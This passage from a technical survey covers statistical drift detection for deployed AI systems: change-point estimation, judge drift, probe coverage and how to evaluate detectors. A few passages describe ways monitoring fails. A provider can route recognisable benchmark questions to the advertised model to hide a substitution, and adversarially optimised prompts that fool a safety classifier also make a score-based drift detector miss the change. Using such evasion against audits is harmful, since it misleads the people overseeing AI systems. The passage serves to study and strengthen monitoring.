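The pooled monitor never detected the mild change. The separate monitors also missed it almost every time when the strong judge scored only 10% of the answers, because each combination then contained very little data. When the strong judge scored every answer, the separate monitors missed the change in 2% of runs. Their median delay in runs that raised an alarm was 327 answers, compared with about 585 when the strong judge scored 30% of them.

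Here too, the correction for many tests required relatively little extra evidence. With 30 tests, the imaginary bettor's wealth has to reach 300 before an alarm, while the same rule would require 50 for five pooled tests. Because wealth multiplies with each favourable result, reaching the higher threshold takes only about 46% more evidence. None of the separate monitors raised a false alarm in the unchanged runs.

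The experiment's design favours separate monitoring because the injected fault covered exactly one of the predefined topics. A real fault might affect parts of several topics, or requests that share a phrase nobody thought to track. The experiment also injected few distinct answers, with the mild change drawing on 21 real answers and the severe one repeating a single answer. For other combinations of topic and quality, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, and it was close to zero for complexity and verbosity.

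### Separating a changed judge from a changed system

An alarm in one group could mean that either the system or the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* tells these apart using anchors, a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. The current judge rescores one anchor at regular intervals, and a second betting test tracks the gap between its scores and the human scores. The anchors never change, so a shift in the gap must come from the judge.

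If only the main monitor raises an alarm, the verdict is that the system changed. If the anchor test raises an alarm before the main monitor, or within a set number of answers after it, the verdict is that the judge changed. The anchor test therefore has to detect a changed judge before the judge's scores set off the main monitor and this waiting period ends.

One experiment lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one rescored after every five answers, the method correctly attributed the drop to the judge in all 60 runs. With 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20 answers, it wrongly attributed the drop to the system in 48 of the 60. Too small an anchor set can therefore make an operator confident in the wrong explanation.

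Two other experiments used real changes to the judge. In one, a new prompt told the judge to grade more strictly. With 200 anchors and a waiting period of 50 answers, the method wrongly attributed the change to the system in 29 of 120 runs. A waiting period of 300 reduced this to 10, and to none on a second dataset of text summaries, where the stricter prompt had lowered the scores further. In half of the 120 runs the system had also changed, and the method counts "judge" as the correct verdict for those runs too. A "judge" verdict therefore does not rule out a change in the system, and the operator still has to test the system again with a new baseline.

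The other real change replaced the judge with a newer, slightly more lenient model. The larger anchor set detected this in all 60 runs, after a median of 498 answers, and the smaller set detected it in only four. The main monitor responds only to falling scores, so a more lenient judge could not have triggered it. The absence of wrong verdicts in this experiment is therefore weak evidence for the method.

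The anchors can miss changes too, because the second test pools all topics. If the judge became stricter only towards computer code, the other topics would dilute the change. The human scores can also go out of date when standards change, and the operator then needs to have the anchors rescored.

### Several outputs from one session

Sessions and users form groups as well. The earlier calculation for conversations with five correlated outputs is one case of a general formula. With $m$ outputs per session and a pairwise correlation of ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

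$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 10 outputs per session and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the required sample is 5.5 times as large as it would be for independent outputs. A day's 500 graded outputs then contain as much information as about 91 independent ones. Detecting a 10% affected share through the overall pass rate would take nearly seven days instead of just over one.

Grading more outputs from the same sessions adds very little information. If outputs within a session have a correlation of 0.5, even a long session gives no more information than two independent outputs. The operator therefore learns more by grading one output from each of 500 sessions than ten from each of 50. The difference is even larger for a fault that follows the user through a session, as the sticky routing error of 2025 did. If such a fault affects 1% of sessions, a sample from 50 sessions misses it completely 61%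 of the time, compared with 0.7% for a sample from 500.

In the API audits simulated by Fang and colleagues, each request contains up to ten factual questions, and the provider sends the whole request to a single model. Counting the ten answers as independent signs of model substitution would exaggerate the evidence, because they all come from the same model. The test therefore treats each request as one observation, so 300 questions in groups of ten provide only 30 observations.

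### Fixed probes and live traffic

The statistics matter only if the sample contains some affected requests. Suppose that a fault appears in one request type in 1,000, and that the operator tests the system with 200 distinct probes, which are test requests chosen at random from those types. The chance that none of them triggers the fault is

$$0.999^{200} \approx 82\%$$

Repeating the same probes does not reduce the 82% chance of missing the fault. If the operator runs all 200 every day for a year, the 73,000 results measure the system's behaviour on those probes very precisely but don't cover any other requests. Adding new probes or live requests each day extends the coverage.

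| Time | The same 200 probes every day | 200 new probes every day | 500 live requests every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 82% | 82% | 61% |
| 7 days | 82% | 25% | 3% |
| 30 days | 82% | 0.2% | Nearly 0% |

The table gives the chance that the sample contains no triggering request, assuming that the trigger is equally common in live traffic. Even if the sample contains one, the judge still has to recognise the bad answer. Fixed probes make this easier because the operator knows the right answers and can compare today's response with yesterday's response to the same request. A change in the mix of traffic therefore cannot cause an alarm. With live traffic, the operator usually has neither known answers nor repeated requests to compare.

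A provider with a reason to hide the change can also evade fixed probes. Cai and colleagues point out that it can recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the advertised model. Zhu and colleagues reduce this risk by using prompts from real conversations. Fang and colleagues instead generate new questions, and creating 3,696 of them for six models cost about $7. But new factual questions would not detect a provider that substitutes the model only for programming requests, and Fang and colleagues warn that such routing also invalidates their estimates of the substituted share.

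Some triggers depend on the circumstances of a request, not its wording. A probe set that opened a new session for every question could not have triggered the idle-session bug of March 2026, however many questions it contained. A random sample of live traffic would have included the affected sessions in proportion to their share of traffic. The operator could then have turned a failed session, including the hour of inactivity, into a fixed probe to check whether the repair worked.

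## Estimating when a change began and when it became detectable

After an alarm, the operator knows that the system has probably changed, but not when the change began. Knowing the start date helps the operator decide which past outputs to recheck, which users to inform and which software update to suspect. Assareh and Mengersen (2012), in *Change Point Estimation in Monitoring Survival Time*, make the same point about hospitals, where a more accurate date narrows the period that doctors search for the cause of a change in patient outcomes.

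Four dates are easy to confuse. The table lists them for the example service, assuming the affected share starts from zero on 1 March and grows by 0.1 percentage points a day.

| Date | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | The behaviour begins to change | 1 March |
| Earliest detectable point | A given detector would notice the change by now with a stated probability, here 80% | 7 April |
| Alarm | The detector's statistic crosses its threshold | 12 April |
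| Estimated onset | An analyst's reconstruction of the onset after the alarm | 15 March |

The onset is the date the behaviour began to change, which can be later than the date its cause appeared. The compiler bug of 2025, for instance, existed before it began to affect Claude's answers. Of the four dates, only the alarm appears directly in the operator's records. The earliest detectable point is calculated from probabilities, so an actual alarm can come before it by luck, or well after it.

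### Calculating the earliest detectable point

The calculation needs an assumed change, a detector, a limit on false alarms and a required power. Suppose the operator runs a single test of the average pass rate since the onset, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. On day $s$ after the onset the affected share is $0.001s$, so its average over the first $t$ days is $0.0005t$. Affected outputs pass 40 percentage points less often, which makes the average fall $0.0002t$. The test reaches 80% power when this fall equals 2.4865 standard errors:

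$$0.0002\,t = \frac{2.4865 \times 0.4}{\sqrt{500\,t}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t^{3/2} \approx 222 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t \approx 37 \text{ days}$$

When the change first becomes detectable, the affected share is about 3.7%. If the service delivers 10,000 outputs a day, its users have received about 6,800 affected outputs by then. If the share grew a tenth as fast, the change would first become detectable after about 170 days, at a share of 1.7%.

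The next table uses the same growing change and varies everything else. Each row assumes an exactly known baseline and one test on the day in question.

| Test | False-alarm limit | Power | Days after onset | Affected share by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate since onset | 5% | 50% | 28 | 2.8% |
| Pass rate since onset | 5% | 80% | 37 | 3.7% |
| Pass rate since onset | 5% | 95% | 44 | 4.4% |
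| Pass rate since onset | 0.1% | 80% | 50 | 5.0% |
| Pass rate on the latest day | 5% | 80% | 114 | 11.4% |
| Pass rate over the latest 7 days | 5% | 80% | 46 | 4.6% |
| Pass rate over the latest 30 days | 5% | 80% | 35 | 3.5% |
| Flags since onset from a judge with 90% sensitivity and 1% false positives | 5% | 80% | 9 | 0.9% |
| A perfect mark | None occur | 80% | 2.5 | 0.25% |

When a change becomes detectable depends on the test as well as the AI system. The same change becomes detectable after two and a half days with one test and after nearly four months with another, so a claim that a fault "became detectable on 7 April" means little unless it specifies the detector, the false-alarm limit and the power.

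A real operator doesn't know when the change began, so a test of the average since onset is an idealisation. For a growing change, the 30-day window does slightly better than even this idealised test, because it leaves out the first days, when the change had hardly affected any outputs.

Repeated checks also delay the point at which a change becomes detectable. An operator who tests every evening for 50 days can keep the total chance of a false alarm below 5% by allowing a 0.1% chance per test. The test then reaches 80% power on day 50, whereas a single test at the 5% level would reach it on day 37.

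### Simulation when outputs depend on each other

The formula assumes that grades are independent. With the correlated conversations of the earlier example, the variance is 2.2 times as large and the 37 days become 48. This correction works only if the operator knows the correlation and it stays constant. Grades may also depend on the hour, the customer or a difficult topic that many users raise at once.

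Simulation can replace the formula in such cases:

1. The operator builds artificial streams by drawing whole conversations, or whole days, from the baseline record. Outputs that belong together then stay together.
2. The operator runs the detector on many unchanged streams and sets the threshold that gives the permitted share of false alarms.
3. The operator inserts the assumed change into further streams, for example by turning some passes into failures in a growing share of conversations.
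4. For each day after the onset, the operator counts how many of these streams have produced an alarm. The earliest detectable point is the first day on which the count reaches 80%.

With 1,000 changed streams, the standard error of the estimated power is about 1.3 percentage points when power is near 80%, which is accurate enough for most purposes. A very low false-alarm limit requires many more unchanged streams because the threshold depends on rare events.

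Simulation can be useful even for independent data. In *Detecting A Single Change-point*, Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz (2022) compared simulated thresholds with those from a standard large-sample formula and found that the formula's were roughly twice as high as necessary. For dependent data, the most important choice is what to draw in the simulation. *Detecting Multiple Change Points Using Adaptive Regression Splines* tests for a change by shuffling blocks of data, using single-observation blocks when the noise is independent. Longer blocks preserve more of the dependence but leave fewer blocks to shuffle. A 30-day baseline contains only four full weeks, so it provides little information about how much one week normally differs from another.

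### Two statistics on the same data

*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), from Santander's AI laboratory, uses a simulation to compare two detectors that differ only in what they measure. In the simulation, a group of agents chose among eight kinds of action, one of them prohibited. Each run had 300 steps with 400 decisions per step, and half of the 200 runs contained a change.

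The change had two stages. For 70 steps the agents only shifted their choices among the seven permitted actions. After that, the prohibited action became more common, and a violation began when its share passed 10%. One detector tracked the share of prohibited actions. The other compared the whole distribution of actions with the expected one:

$$M_2 = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{JS}}(P_{\text{observed}}, P_{\text{expected}})}{\log 2}$$

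Here $D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. $M_2$ is 1 when the distributions match and 0 when they do not overlap.

With false-alarm rates of at most 5% for both detectors, the median alarm came 65 steps before the violation for $M_2$ and 12 steps before it for the other detector. These lead times are measured back from the violation, whereas detection delay is measured from the onset. The violation came at least 70 steps after the onset, so a typical $M_2$ alarm came at least about five steps after the onset.

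The size of the gap follows from the simulation's design, which rearranged only permitted actions for 70 steps, a change that a count of prohibited actions cannot detect. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues therefore do not claim that $M_2$ is better in general. $M_2$ would lose its head start if a change began with the prohibited action, and it can miss harm that leaves the measured distribution unchanged. The experiment does confirm that a change can become detectable much earlier with one detector than with another, even when both have equal data and equal false-alarm limits.

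### The median of 73 interactions in "Agent Drift"

A published figure for when drift began may reflect the detector more than the agent. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) simulated 847 workflows in which several AI agents worked together on business tasks, so its results come from a model of how such agents might behave rather than from recordings of real ones.

Rath's Agent Stability Index combines 12 quantities, each scaled so that 1 means perfect stability. It gives 30% of the weight to consistency of responses, 25% each to tool use and coordination between agents, and 20% to behavioural boundaries, such as answer length and how often people have to intervene. The first 20 interactions of a workflow serve as its baseline. After that, the index covers a rolling window of 50 interactions.

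Under the heading "Early Onset", the paper reports that drift became detectable, defined as an index below 0.85, after a median of 73 interactions (interquartile range 52 to 114). The paper's alarm rule is stricter, requiring an index below 0.75 in three consecutive windows.

The first full window ends at interaction 50 if windows can include the baseline, and at interaction 70 if they can't. The lower quartile is 52, so the windows must have included baseline interactions, unless Rath also used incomplete windows. If all the windows were full, a quarter of the results fall within two interactions of the earliest possible moment. The window that ends at interaction 52 still contains 18 of the 20 baseline interactions.

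The median of 73 is only 23 interactions after the first full window and three after the first window with no baseline data. Much of that count is therefore waiting time that the detector imposes. An agent that changed at interaction 25 and one that changed at interaction 45 could both first appear unstable soon after interaction 50. Workflows with fewer than 50 interactions never fill a window, and the simulated workflows ranged from 5 to 1,847 interactions.

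The detection time also depends on the threshold. Rath reports that the index fell by 0.08 per 50 interactions during the first 100, and unprotected workflows in a related test started at 0.94. At that rate, the index would pass 0.85 after about 56 interactions and 0.75 after about 119, although the underlying decline is the same. The figure of 73 is best read as a detection time for one index, window and threshold. Repeating the simulation with windows of 25 and 100 interactions would show how much of that figure reflects the agents' behaviour rather than the window length.

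### Estimating the onset from the data

CUSUM, the detector that accumulates evidence and resets at zero, can also estimate when a change began, using the sum it already keeps. The estimated start is the first output after the sum was last at zero before the alarm. In the earlier example with eight grades, the sum was last at zero after output 6, so the estimated start is output 7. Ewan Page proposed this estimator along with the detector. Its main weakness, as Assareh and Mengersen note, is that it gives no measure of uncertainty.

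Maximum likelihood gives the same date when the analyst knows the distributions before and after the change. When the size of the change is unknown, the analyst can try every way to split the $n$ grades into an earlier part of $k$ and a later part of $n-k$, and choose the split with the largest value of

$$C_k = \sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n}}\;\left|\bar{x}_{1:k} - \bar{x}_{k+1:n}\right|$$

where the two terms inside the bars are the average grades of the two parts. The square root favours splits with plenty of data on both sides, because an average over very few grades can differ greatly by chance.

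Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz explain that more data make a change of this kind easier to detect but hardly improve the estimate of when it began. Only the grades close to the onset help to date it, and a longer record adds none of those. The accuracy of the estimate depends mainly on the size of the change. An operator who has missed a small change for months may therefore collect overwhelming evidence that it happened and still not know which week it began.

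Assareh and Mengersen use a Bayesian method, which gives a probability for each possible onset date instead of a single date. They start by treating every date up to the alarm as equally likely, and base their assumption about the probable size of the change on what the chart was tuned to detect. They then use the data to update these probabilities. In simulations modelled on heart-surgery patients at a British hospital, the method located changes more accurately than CUSUM's last zero. It also adjusted for each patient's risk before surgery. An operator could similarly adjust for each request's difficulty if the baseline record shows how difficulty affects the pass rate.

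### Confidence sets after an alarm

A confidence set lists the plausible dates for when a change began. Standard methods for constructing one assume that the analyst fixed the amount of data in advance, but when a detector stops depends on the data. Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, developed confidence sets that remain valid after an alarm from any detector.

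Their method tests each date $t$ up to the alarm as a possible onset. If the change really began earlier, some of the outputs just before $t$ should look changed. If it began later, some of the outputs just after $t$ should look normal. When the analyst knows both distributions, the statistic is the stronger of these two kinds of evidence:

$$M_t = \max\left\{\max_{j<t}\prod_{i=j}^{t-1}\frac{P_{\text{after}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{old}}(x_i)},\;\; \max_{t\le j\le\tau}\prod_{i=t}^{j}\frac{P_{\text{old}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{after}}(x_i)}\right\}$$

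where τ is the time of the alarm. The set keeps every $t$ for which $M_t$ stays below a threshold.

The guarantee applies only when the alarm comes at or after the onset. With $T$ as the true onset and $\mathcal{C}$ as the set,

$$P(T \in \mathcal{C} \mid \tau \ge T) \ge 1-\alpha$$

Saha and Ramdas prove that a stronger guarantee is impossible for detectors such as CUSUM, which are certain to raise a false alarm eventually. If the alarm is false, the change has not happened yet or never will, so no set of past dates can contain it.

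The condition also affects the threshold. The probability of wrongly rejecting the true onset $t$ must be at most α times the probability that the detector has raised no alarm before $t$ in normal operation. If α is 10% and the detector has a 50% chance of a false alarm before $t$, the test may wrongly reject $t$ at most 5% of the time. The analyst can estimate the probability of no alarm by running the detector on simulated normal data, without knowing how it works.

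In their simulations with a 90% target, the sets contained the onset in about 90% of runs with genuine alarms. In one setting, the sets contained the onset in 86% of all runs when the change came at observation 100, but only 55% when it came at observation 500, because more runs had already stopped with a false alarm. An operator who reports a 90% confidence set should therefore add that it assumes a real change. An older method by Wu, designed specifically for CUSUM, contained the onset in only 77% to 84% of runs with genuine alarms.

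The sets contained an average of 9 to 10 observations for a shift of one standard deviation, 23 to 24 for a shift of 0.6, and 34 to 35 for a shift of 0.5, so their size is roughly proportional to one over the square of the shift. If this pattern continues for much smaller shifts, a 10% affected share in the example service would give a set of about 900 outputs, or just under two days, and a 1% share would give about 90,000 outputs, or six months. Six months is longer than the 100 days the example CUSUM averages between false alarms, so the set might exclude hardly any date in the record.

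These sizes also depend on knowing the distributions. When the method assumed only that the mean was at most 0.25 before the change and at least 0.75 after it, the average set for a shift of one standard deviation grew to about 24 observations.

*Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) later removed the need to know the distributions at all. The newer method takes a candidate onset date and ranks each score among all the scores since that date. If the date is the true onset, all these scores come from the changed system and their ranks are random. If the date is too early, the scores reflect both old and new behaviour, and their ranks show a pattern. A similar comparison, run backwards in time, rules out dates that are too late.

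In one of their examples, a winery bottles white wine until red wine enters the line by mistake. The first red wine was number 400, and the method placed the start no earlier than number 387 at 90% confidence, so the winery could treat the first 386 wines as white. An operator could use the same kind of lower bound to decide which outputs need no second review, even without knowing exactly when the change began.

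Another example used images of handwritten digits, with a change at image 400. When all the images changed from 3s to 7s, the set ran from 395 to 400. When the share of 7s rose from 20% to 80%, the set ran from 396 to 407, twice as many images. Each result comes from a single run, and even the second change is far larger than one that affects a few per cent of cases.

### Biased dates for small and intermittent changes

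Estimates of the size of a small change can be biased upward as well as imprecise. Analysts estimate the size only after a detector has found a change, and a detector with low power finds one mostly when chance exaggerates the difference. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz simulated a change that their test detected about half the time, and the average estimate of its size was 62% too high. When power was above 97%, the error was 6% to 7%.

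With the same bias, a 10% affected share in the example service would be estimated as 16%. The operator might then plan a follow-up test with about 240 outputs, although detecting the real share with 80% power takes about 620. The smaller test would miss the fault more than half the time, and the operator could wrongly conclude that it had gone away.

The estimated date of a change can also be biased towards the middle of the record. *Detecting Multiple Change Points Using Adaptive Regression Splines* (2018) found this bias in series of 100 observations when the change lay near either end. Maximum likelihood reduced the bias but did not remove it. Soon after an alarm, the onset usually lies near the end of the record, so the bias makes the change look older than it is.

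Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz found that when nothing has changed, the estimated date of a false alarm tends to lie near the beginning or end of the data. An analyst who knows that a real change must last for some minimum number of outputs can exclude splits that leave fewer outputs than that on either side. Doing so also allows a lower detection threshold.

Estimates of when a gradual change began tend to be late. The usual methods fit a sudden step, but the affected share in the example grows steadily from zero. With a long baseline and no random variation, the best-fitting step lies one third of the way from the onset to the last observation. An analyst who examines the data on day 42 would therefore date the change to day 14, which is 15 March rather than the true onset of 1 March.

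Intermittent changes cause larger errors because normal outputs between bursts lower the CUSUM. In the example service, two normal days after a one-day burst at a 10% affected share will usually return it to zero. If a second burst then triggers the alarm, using the last zero as the start date places the change at the start of that burst, three days too late. With a longer history of bursts, the error could be weeks, and the operator might blame an update that came after the fault began.

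Confidence sets don't solve this problem. The 2026 method assumes that the order of outputs after the onset doesn't matter, which is false when normal and affected periods alternate. The set may exclude the true onset because the normal outputs after the first burst count as evidence that the change hadn't begun. An analyst who suspects bursts should search the earlier record separately for each one and treat the date from the alarm as the start of the latest burst.

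### Onset between periodic evaluations

Many operators evaluate a system at intervals instead of continuously. If one evaluation finds no fault and the next one does, operators can conclude that the change began between the two only if an evaluation almost never misses the fault.

Suppose that each evaluation independently misses it with probability $m$. The chance of $k$ clean results in a row after the onset is $m^k$. With a miss rate of 50%, three clean results after the onset have a probability of one in eight, so they are weak evidence that the change had not yet begun. To rule out an earlier onset at the 5% level, the operator needs enough clean results to make $m^k$ at most 5%:

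$$k \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln m}$$

| Miss rate per evaluation | Clean results needed | Possible period of onset with weekly evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 1 week |
| 20% | 2 | 2 weeks |
| 50% | 5 | 5 weeks |
| 86% | 20 | 20 weeks |

The last row describes an intermittent change. If the fault is active on one day in five and a test on an active day has 72% power, each weekly one-day evaluation has only a 14% chance of detecting it. The operator would wait seven weeks on average for the first bad result, and could then narrow the onset only to a 20-week period.

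The calculation fails if the misses are not independent, for example when a fixed set of probes never triggers the fault. If the first bad evaluation is a false alarm, the calculation also estimates a date for an onset that never happened.

### How long an evaluation stays informative

Zhang and Esposito (October 2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, give a real example of a change that began between two evaluations. They followed a voice-and-video agent that conducts job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Human reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews from March to August 2026, in 14 batches about two weeks apart.

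The largest single shift was an improvement of 0.34 standard deviations between the batches of 21 May and 1 June. Each batch contained about 200 recordings. A shift of this size is nearly four times the standard error of the difference between the batches, so a comparison of two such batches would rarely miss it. The drift analysis allows for a longer transition, from 9 May to 1 June. No logged update explains the shift, since the most recent one had been made seven weeks earlier. An unrecorded change in configuration, a silent update by the model's supplier or a different mix of candidates could each have caused it.

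The dates also depended on correcting for differences between reviewers. A reviewer who joined on 21 May scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the other main reviewer did, which hid nearly all of the agent's improvement in the raw averages. Without a reviewer who had scored every batch, an analyst could easily have mistaken the new reviewer's arrival for a change in the agent.

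Zhang and Esposito then asked how long an evaluation remains useful if the firm stops evaluating and deploys nothing new. They modelled the agent's reliability as a random walk, in which unpredictable movements add up from week to week. If $P$ is the variance of the estimate after the last batch and $q$ the variance added each week, the uncertainty reaches the size of an important change $D$ after

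$$h = \frac{D^2 - P}{q} \text{ weeks}$$

They set $D$ to 0.20 standard deviations, the largest shift they observed around a logged update. The estimated weekly movement was 0.086 standard deviations, which gives a $q$ of 0.0074, and their forecasts imply a $P$ of about 0.003. With these values, the firm could no longer tell after about five weeks whether a shift of size $D$ had occurred.

The 95% interval for the five-week estimate is wide, from 1 to 21 weeks, because 14 batches give little information about how fast the score moves. A random walk also fits the data poorly, because the score moved in a few steps. When the model treated both the updates and the late-May shift as separate jumps, the estimated weekly movement fell to zero. The five-week estimate therefore depends largely on one unexplained step in five months, and it could be very different for another agent.

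The best interval between evaluations also depends on costs. When sampling error is small, the best interval in Zhang and Esposito's model is $\sqrt{2c/(\kappa q)}$, where $c$ is the cost of an evaluation and $\kappa$ is the weekly loss per unit of uncertainty (variance) about the agent. Cutting the cost of an evaluation to a quarter would halve the best interval. Zhang and Esposito could not calculate the best interval for this firm because they observed neither $c$ nor $\kappa$.

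## Measuring and reporting misses and delays

Published incidents include only faults that someone found, so measuring misses as well as delays requires changes with known start dates. Evaluators usually inject such changes into a stream of outputs and run the detector on the result.

### Injecting changes

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) explains that test data with known change times typically comes from generators that switch between two kinds of data at fixed times. The tester can then count missed changes and measure the detection delay and the time between false alarms. How much a detector improves a model's accuracy is a poor substitute for these measures. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026) cites a study in which rebuilding a classifier at fixed intervals, without detecting drift,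 gave better accuracy than any of the drift detectors.

For the example service, a tester could use the simulation method described earlier with many kinds of change instead of one. Each injected change has an affected share, a burst length and a start time. Four shares and four burst lengths give 16 combinations. With 100 streams per combination, the standard error of each detection rate is at most 5 percentage points. The start time should be random, because a detector may be weaker just after a reset or when a burst spans two windows.

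Each changed stream also needs a matched control, which is the same stream without the change. Otherwise, false alarms raised after a change begins would count as detections. The earlier daily test, with its 1% chance of a false alarm, would seem to detect 26% of changes within 30 days even if the changes had no effect on its results, but it would also raise an alarm in 26% of the controls over the same period.

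The controls have to resemble real traffic. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) set alarm thresholds on shuffled data so that 5% of unchanged runs would raise a false alarm. With two of the datasets in their original order, 68% to 99% of unchanged runs raised one, because the data were already drifting. Thresholds set on data in the original order removed these false alarms, but the detectors then found almost none of the injected changes.

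Comparing detectors' misses and delays also requires equal false-alarm rates. *What Changed?* (2026) tried to tune several detectors to raise no false alarms on unchanged streams, but DDM and EDDM raised some at every setting. Page–Hinkley stopped raising them only at a threshold that made it miss every change in one type of stream, where ADWIN missed 60%. With ten streams of each type, a result of no alarms is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 26%, so the detectors' rates may be just roughly equal.

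### Why the average delay misleads

Suppose a tester injects 100 lasting changes and runs each stream for another 60 days. Detector A catches 10 of the changes, after 5 days on average. Detector B catches 90, after 20 days on average. A's average delay is a quarter of B's, but A missed 90 changes, and the 10 it caught were probably the easiest. B's average includes difficult changes that A missed.

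The proportion detected by each date gives a fairer comparison. The table uses a hypothetical case in which A raises two alarms on each of days 3 to 7, and B raises ten on every fourth day from day 4 to day 36.

| Days after onset | Detected by A | Detected by B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 20% |
| 20 | 10% | 50% |
| 30 | 10% | 70% |
| 60 | 10% | 90% |

B is ahead from day 4 on. Its median delay is 20 days, while A has no median delay because it detects fewer than half of the changes.

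Statisticians call the undetected runs censored, since the tester knows only that any alarm would have taken more than 60 days. *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis* (2026) treats them with methods developed for medical studies, in which some patients are still alive at the end. One such measure is the average time without an alarm during the first 60 days:

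$$\text{A: } \frac{10 \times 5 + 90 \times 60}{100} = 54.5 \text{ days} \qquad \text{B: } \frac{90 \times 20 + 10 \times 60}{100} = 24 \text{ days}$$

These averages depend on the 60-day limit, so a report has to state it.

If some recordings end earlier than others, the tester can use the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share still undetected at time $t$:

$$\hat{U}(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{a_i}{r_i}\right)$$

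where $a_i$ is the number of alarms on day $t_i$, and $r_i$ is the number of runs still under observation without an alarm just before then. Suppose 20 of 100 runs raise an alarm on day 10, 40 recordings end without one on day 15, and 10 of the remaining 40 runs raise an alarm on day 20. The undetected share is $0.8 \times 0.75 = 60\%$, so the detector has found 40% of the changes by day 20. Counting the short recordings as misses would give 30%, and leaving them out would give 50%.

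The estimate assumes that recordings end for reasons unrelated to the delay. This is often false for incidents in deployed systems, because operators tend to repair the worst faults first. If an alarm is useful only while a burst is active, a burst that ends undetected counts as a miss rather than a censored run.

An alarm before the onset is a false alarm, however close to the onset it comes. However, *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* lists a measure that averages the distance from each alarm to the nearest change, which would treat an alarm two days early like one two days late. The tester must also decide how to count runs that contain an early alarm. If 20% of runs do, and the detector finds the change in 90% of the others, its detection rate is 90% among runs without an early alarm but only 72% among all runs. The report can give either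 figure if it says which one it is. The normal stretch before each onset also shows how long the detector ran without a false alarm.

Published comparisons handle missed detections differently. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* excluded two detectors from some analyses because they had missed changes, so those rankings omit the detectors for which misses mattered most. *Who Drifted* reported the share of runs without an alarm alongside the median delay. *Detection of data drift and outliers affecting machine learning model performance* (2020) also reported misses and delays separately. Its simulations included a sudden change in 25% of the data, which took longer to detect than a change in all of it. They also included a complete change that later disappeared, but this kind of change is easy to detect while it lasts.

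### Eight hundred tests on safety classifiers

A safety classifier scores prompts by how likely they are to be harmful. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests whether a drift detector notices when the prompts reaching such a classifier change. The 800 tests, which Leong calls cells, combine four classifiers, five kinds of change, two window lengths and 20 random seeds.

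Each stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). The detector used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with an equal number from the start of the stream. Leong set the detector's threshold so that about 3% of 50 unchanged streams would raise an alarm. A detection counted as validated only if the alarm came at or after the onset of the new prompts and a separate, unchanged control stream raised no alarm.

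By this standard, 694 of the 800 tests (86.8%) were validated detections. The other 106 were all failures of specificity:

| Reason a test failed | Tests |
|---|---|
| Alarm before the onset only | 61 |
| Alarm in the control only | 38 |
| Both | 7 |
| No alarm in the changed stream | 0 |

How an analyst treats these failures can change the conclusions. Leong estimated how much of the variation in delay came from particular pairings of classifier and change, beyond their separate effects. The estimate was 19% when he left out the 106 failures, but only 2% to 3% when he treated them as undetected changes with long delays. He notes that the second treatment does not suit these failures, because the tests raised alarms too readily.

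The 100-score window had an average delay of 39.7 prompts, compared with 45.6 for the 200-score window, but it produced slightly more false alarms. In the 315 pairs of tests that were valid with both windows, the shorter window detected the change 7.1 prompts sooner. The two false-alarm rates cover different periods: the detector stayed silent for twice the window length, so it could raise a false alarm during the last 300 prompts before the onset with the shorter window, but only during the last 100 with the longer one.

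The controls were weaker than fully matched ones. They ended after 500 prompts, so they could not show how often the detector would have raised an alarm by chance during the 300 prompts in which alarms counted as detections. They also overlapped with the streams used to set the threshold, so the measured false-alarm rates, between 2% and 9.5% depending on the classifier, are not an independent check. For one classifier, harmless traffic from more varied sources raised the false-alarm rate from 4.3% to 23.4%, and setting the threshold on that traffic lowered it to 2.6%.

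The 800 tests produced no misses, but every change in them was lasting and affected every prompt after the onset, so they provide little evidence about rare or intermittent changes. In a separate simulation, Leong mixed a constant share of changed scores into the stream. The KS detector reached 80% power only when 20% of the scores were changed. CUSUM reached 80% power at 4%, the lowest share tested, but took about 930 prompts. These changes were also lasting, and every detector started at the known onset, so none could raise an early alarm.

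Misses were common when the changed prompts did not look unusual to the detector. In another test, the new prompts contained text that an attack program had optimised to make one classifier score them as safe. The detector using that classifier's scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. These runs reused only 22 attack prompts, so they do not give a reliable miss rate, but they show that text that fools a classifier can also cause a detector that relies on its scores to miss the change.

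### Five detectors over 30 days

Singh's comparison of five detectors, whose false alarm results were covered earlier, also measured detection. In those tests, the ages in the income data shifted gradually by a total of 5 to 20 years over ten days. The detectors were the population stability index (PSI), KS, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), least-squares density difference (LSDD), which measures how far two distributions differ, and adversarial validation, which trains a classifier to tell new data from old. The table gives results for daily batches of 200 rows, averaged over five runs.

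| Detector | False-alarm days in 30 | 5-year shift: days with an alarm | 5-year shift: time to detection | 20-year shift: days with an alarm | 20-year shift: time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 1.6 | 40% | 5.2 days | 84% | 2.6 days |
| KS | 0.2 | 30% | 7.4 days | 90% | 2.0 days |
| LSDD | 0.2 | 8% | 7.0 days | 74% | 3.6 days |
| Adversarial validation | 0.4 | 0% | None | 46% | 6.4 days |
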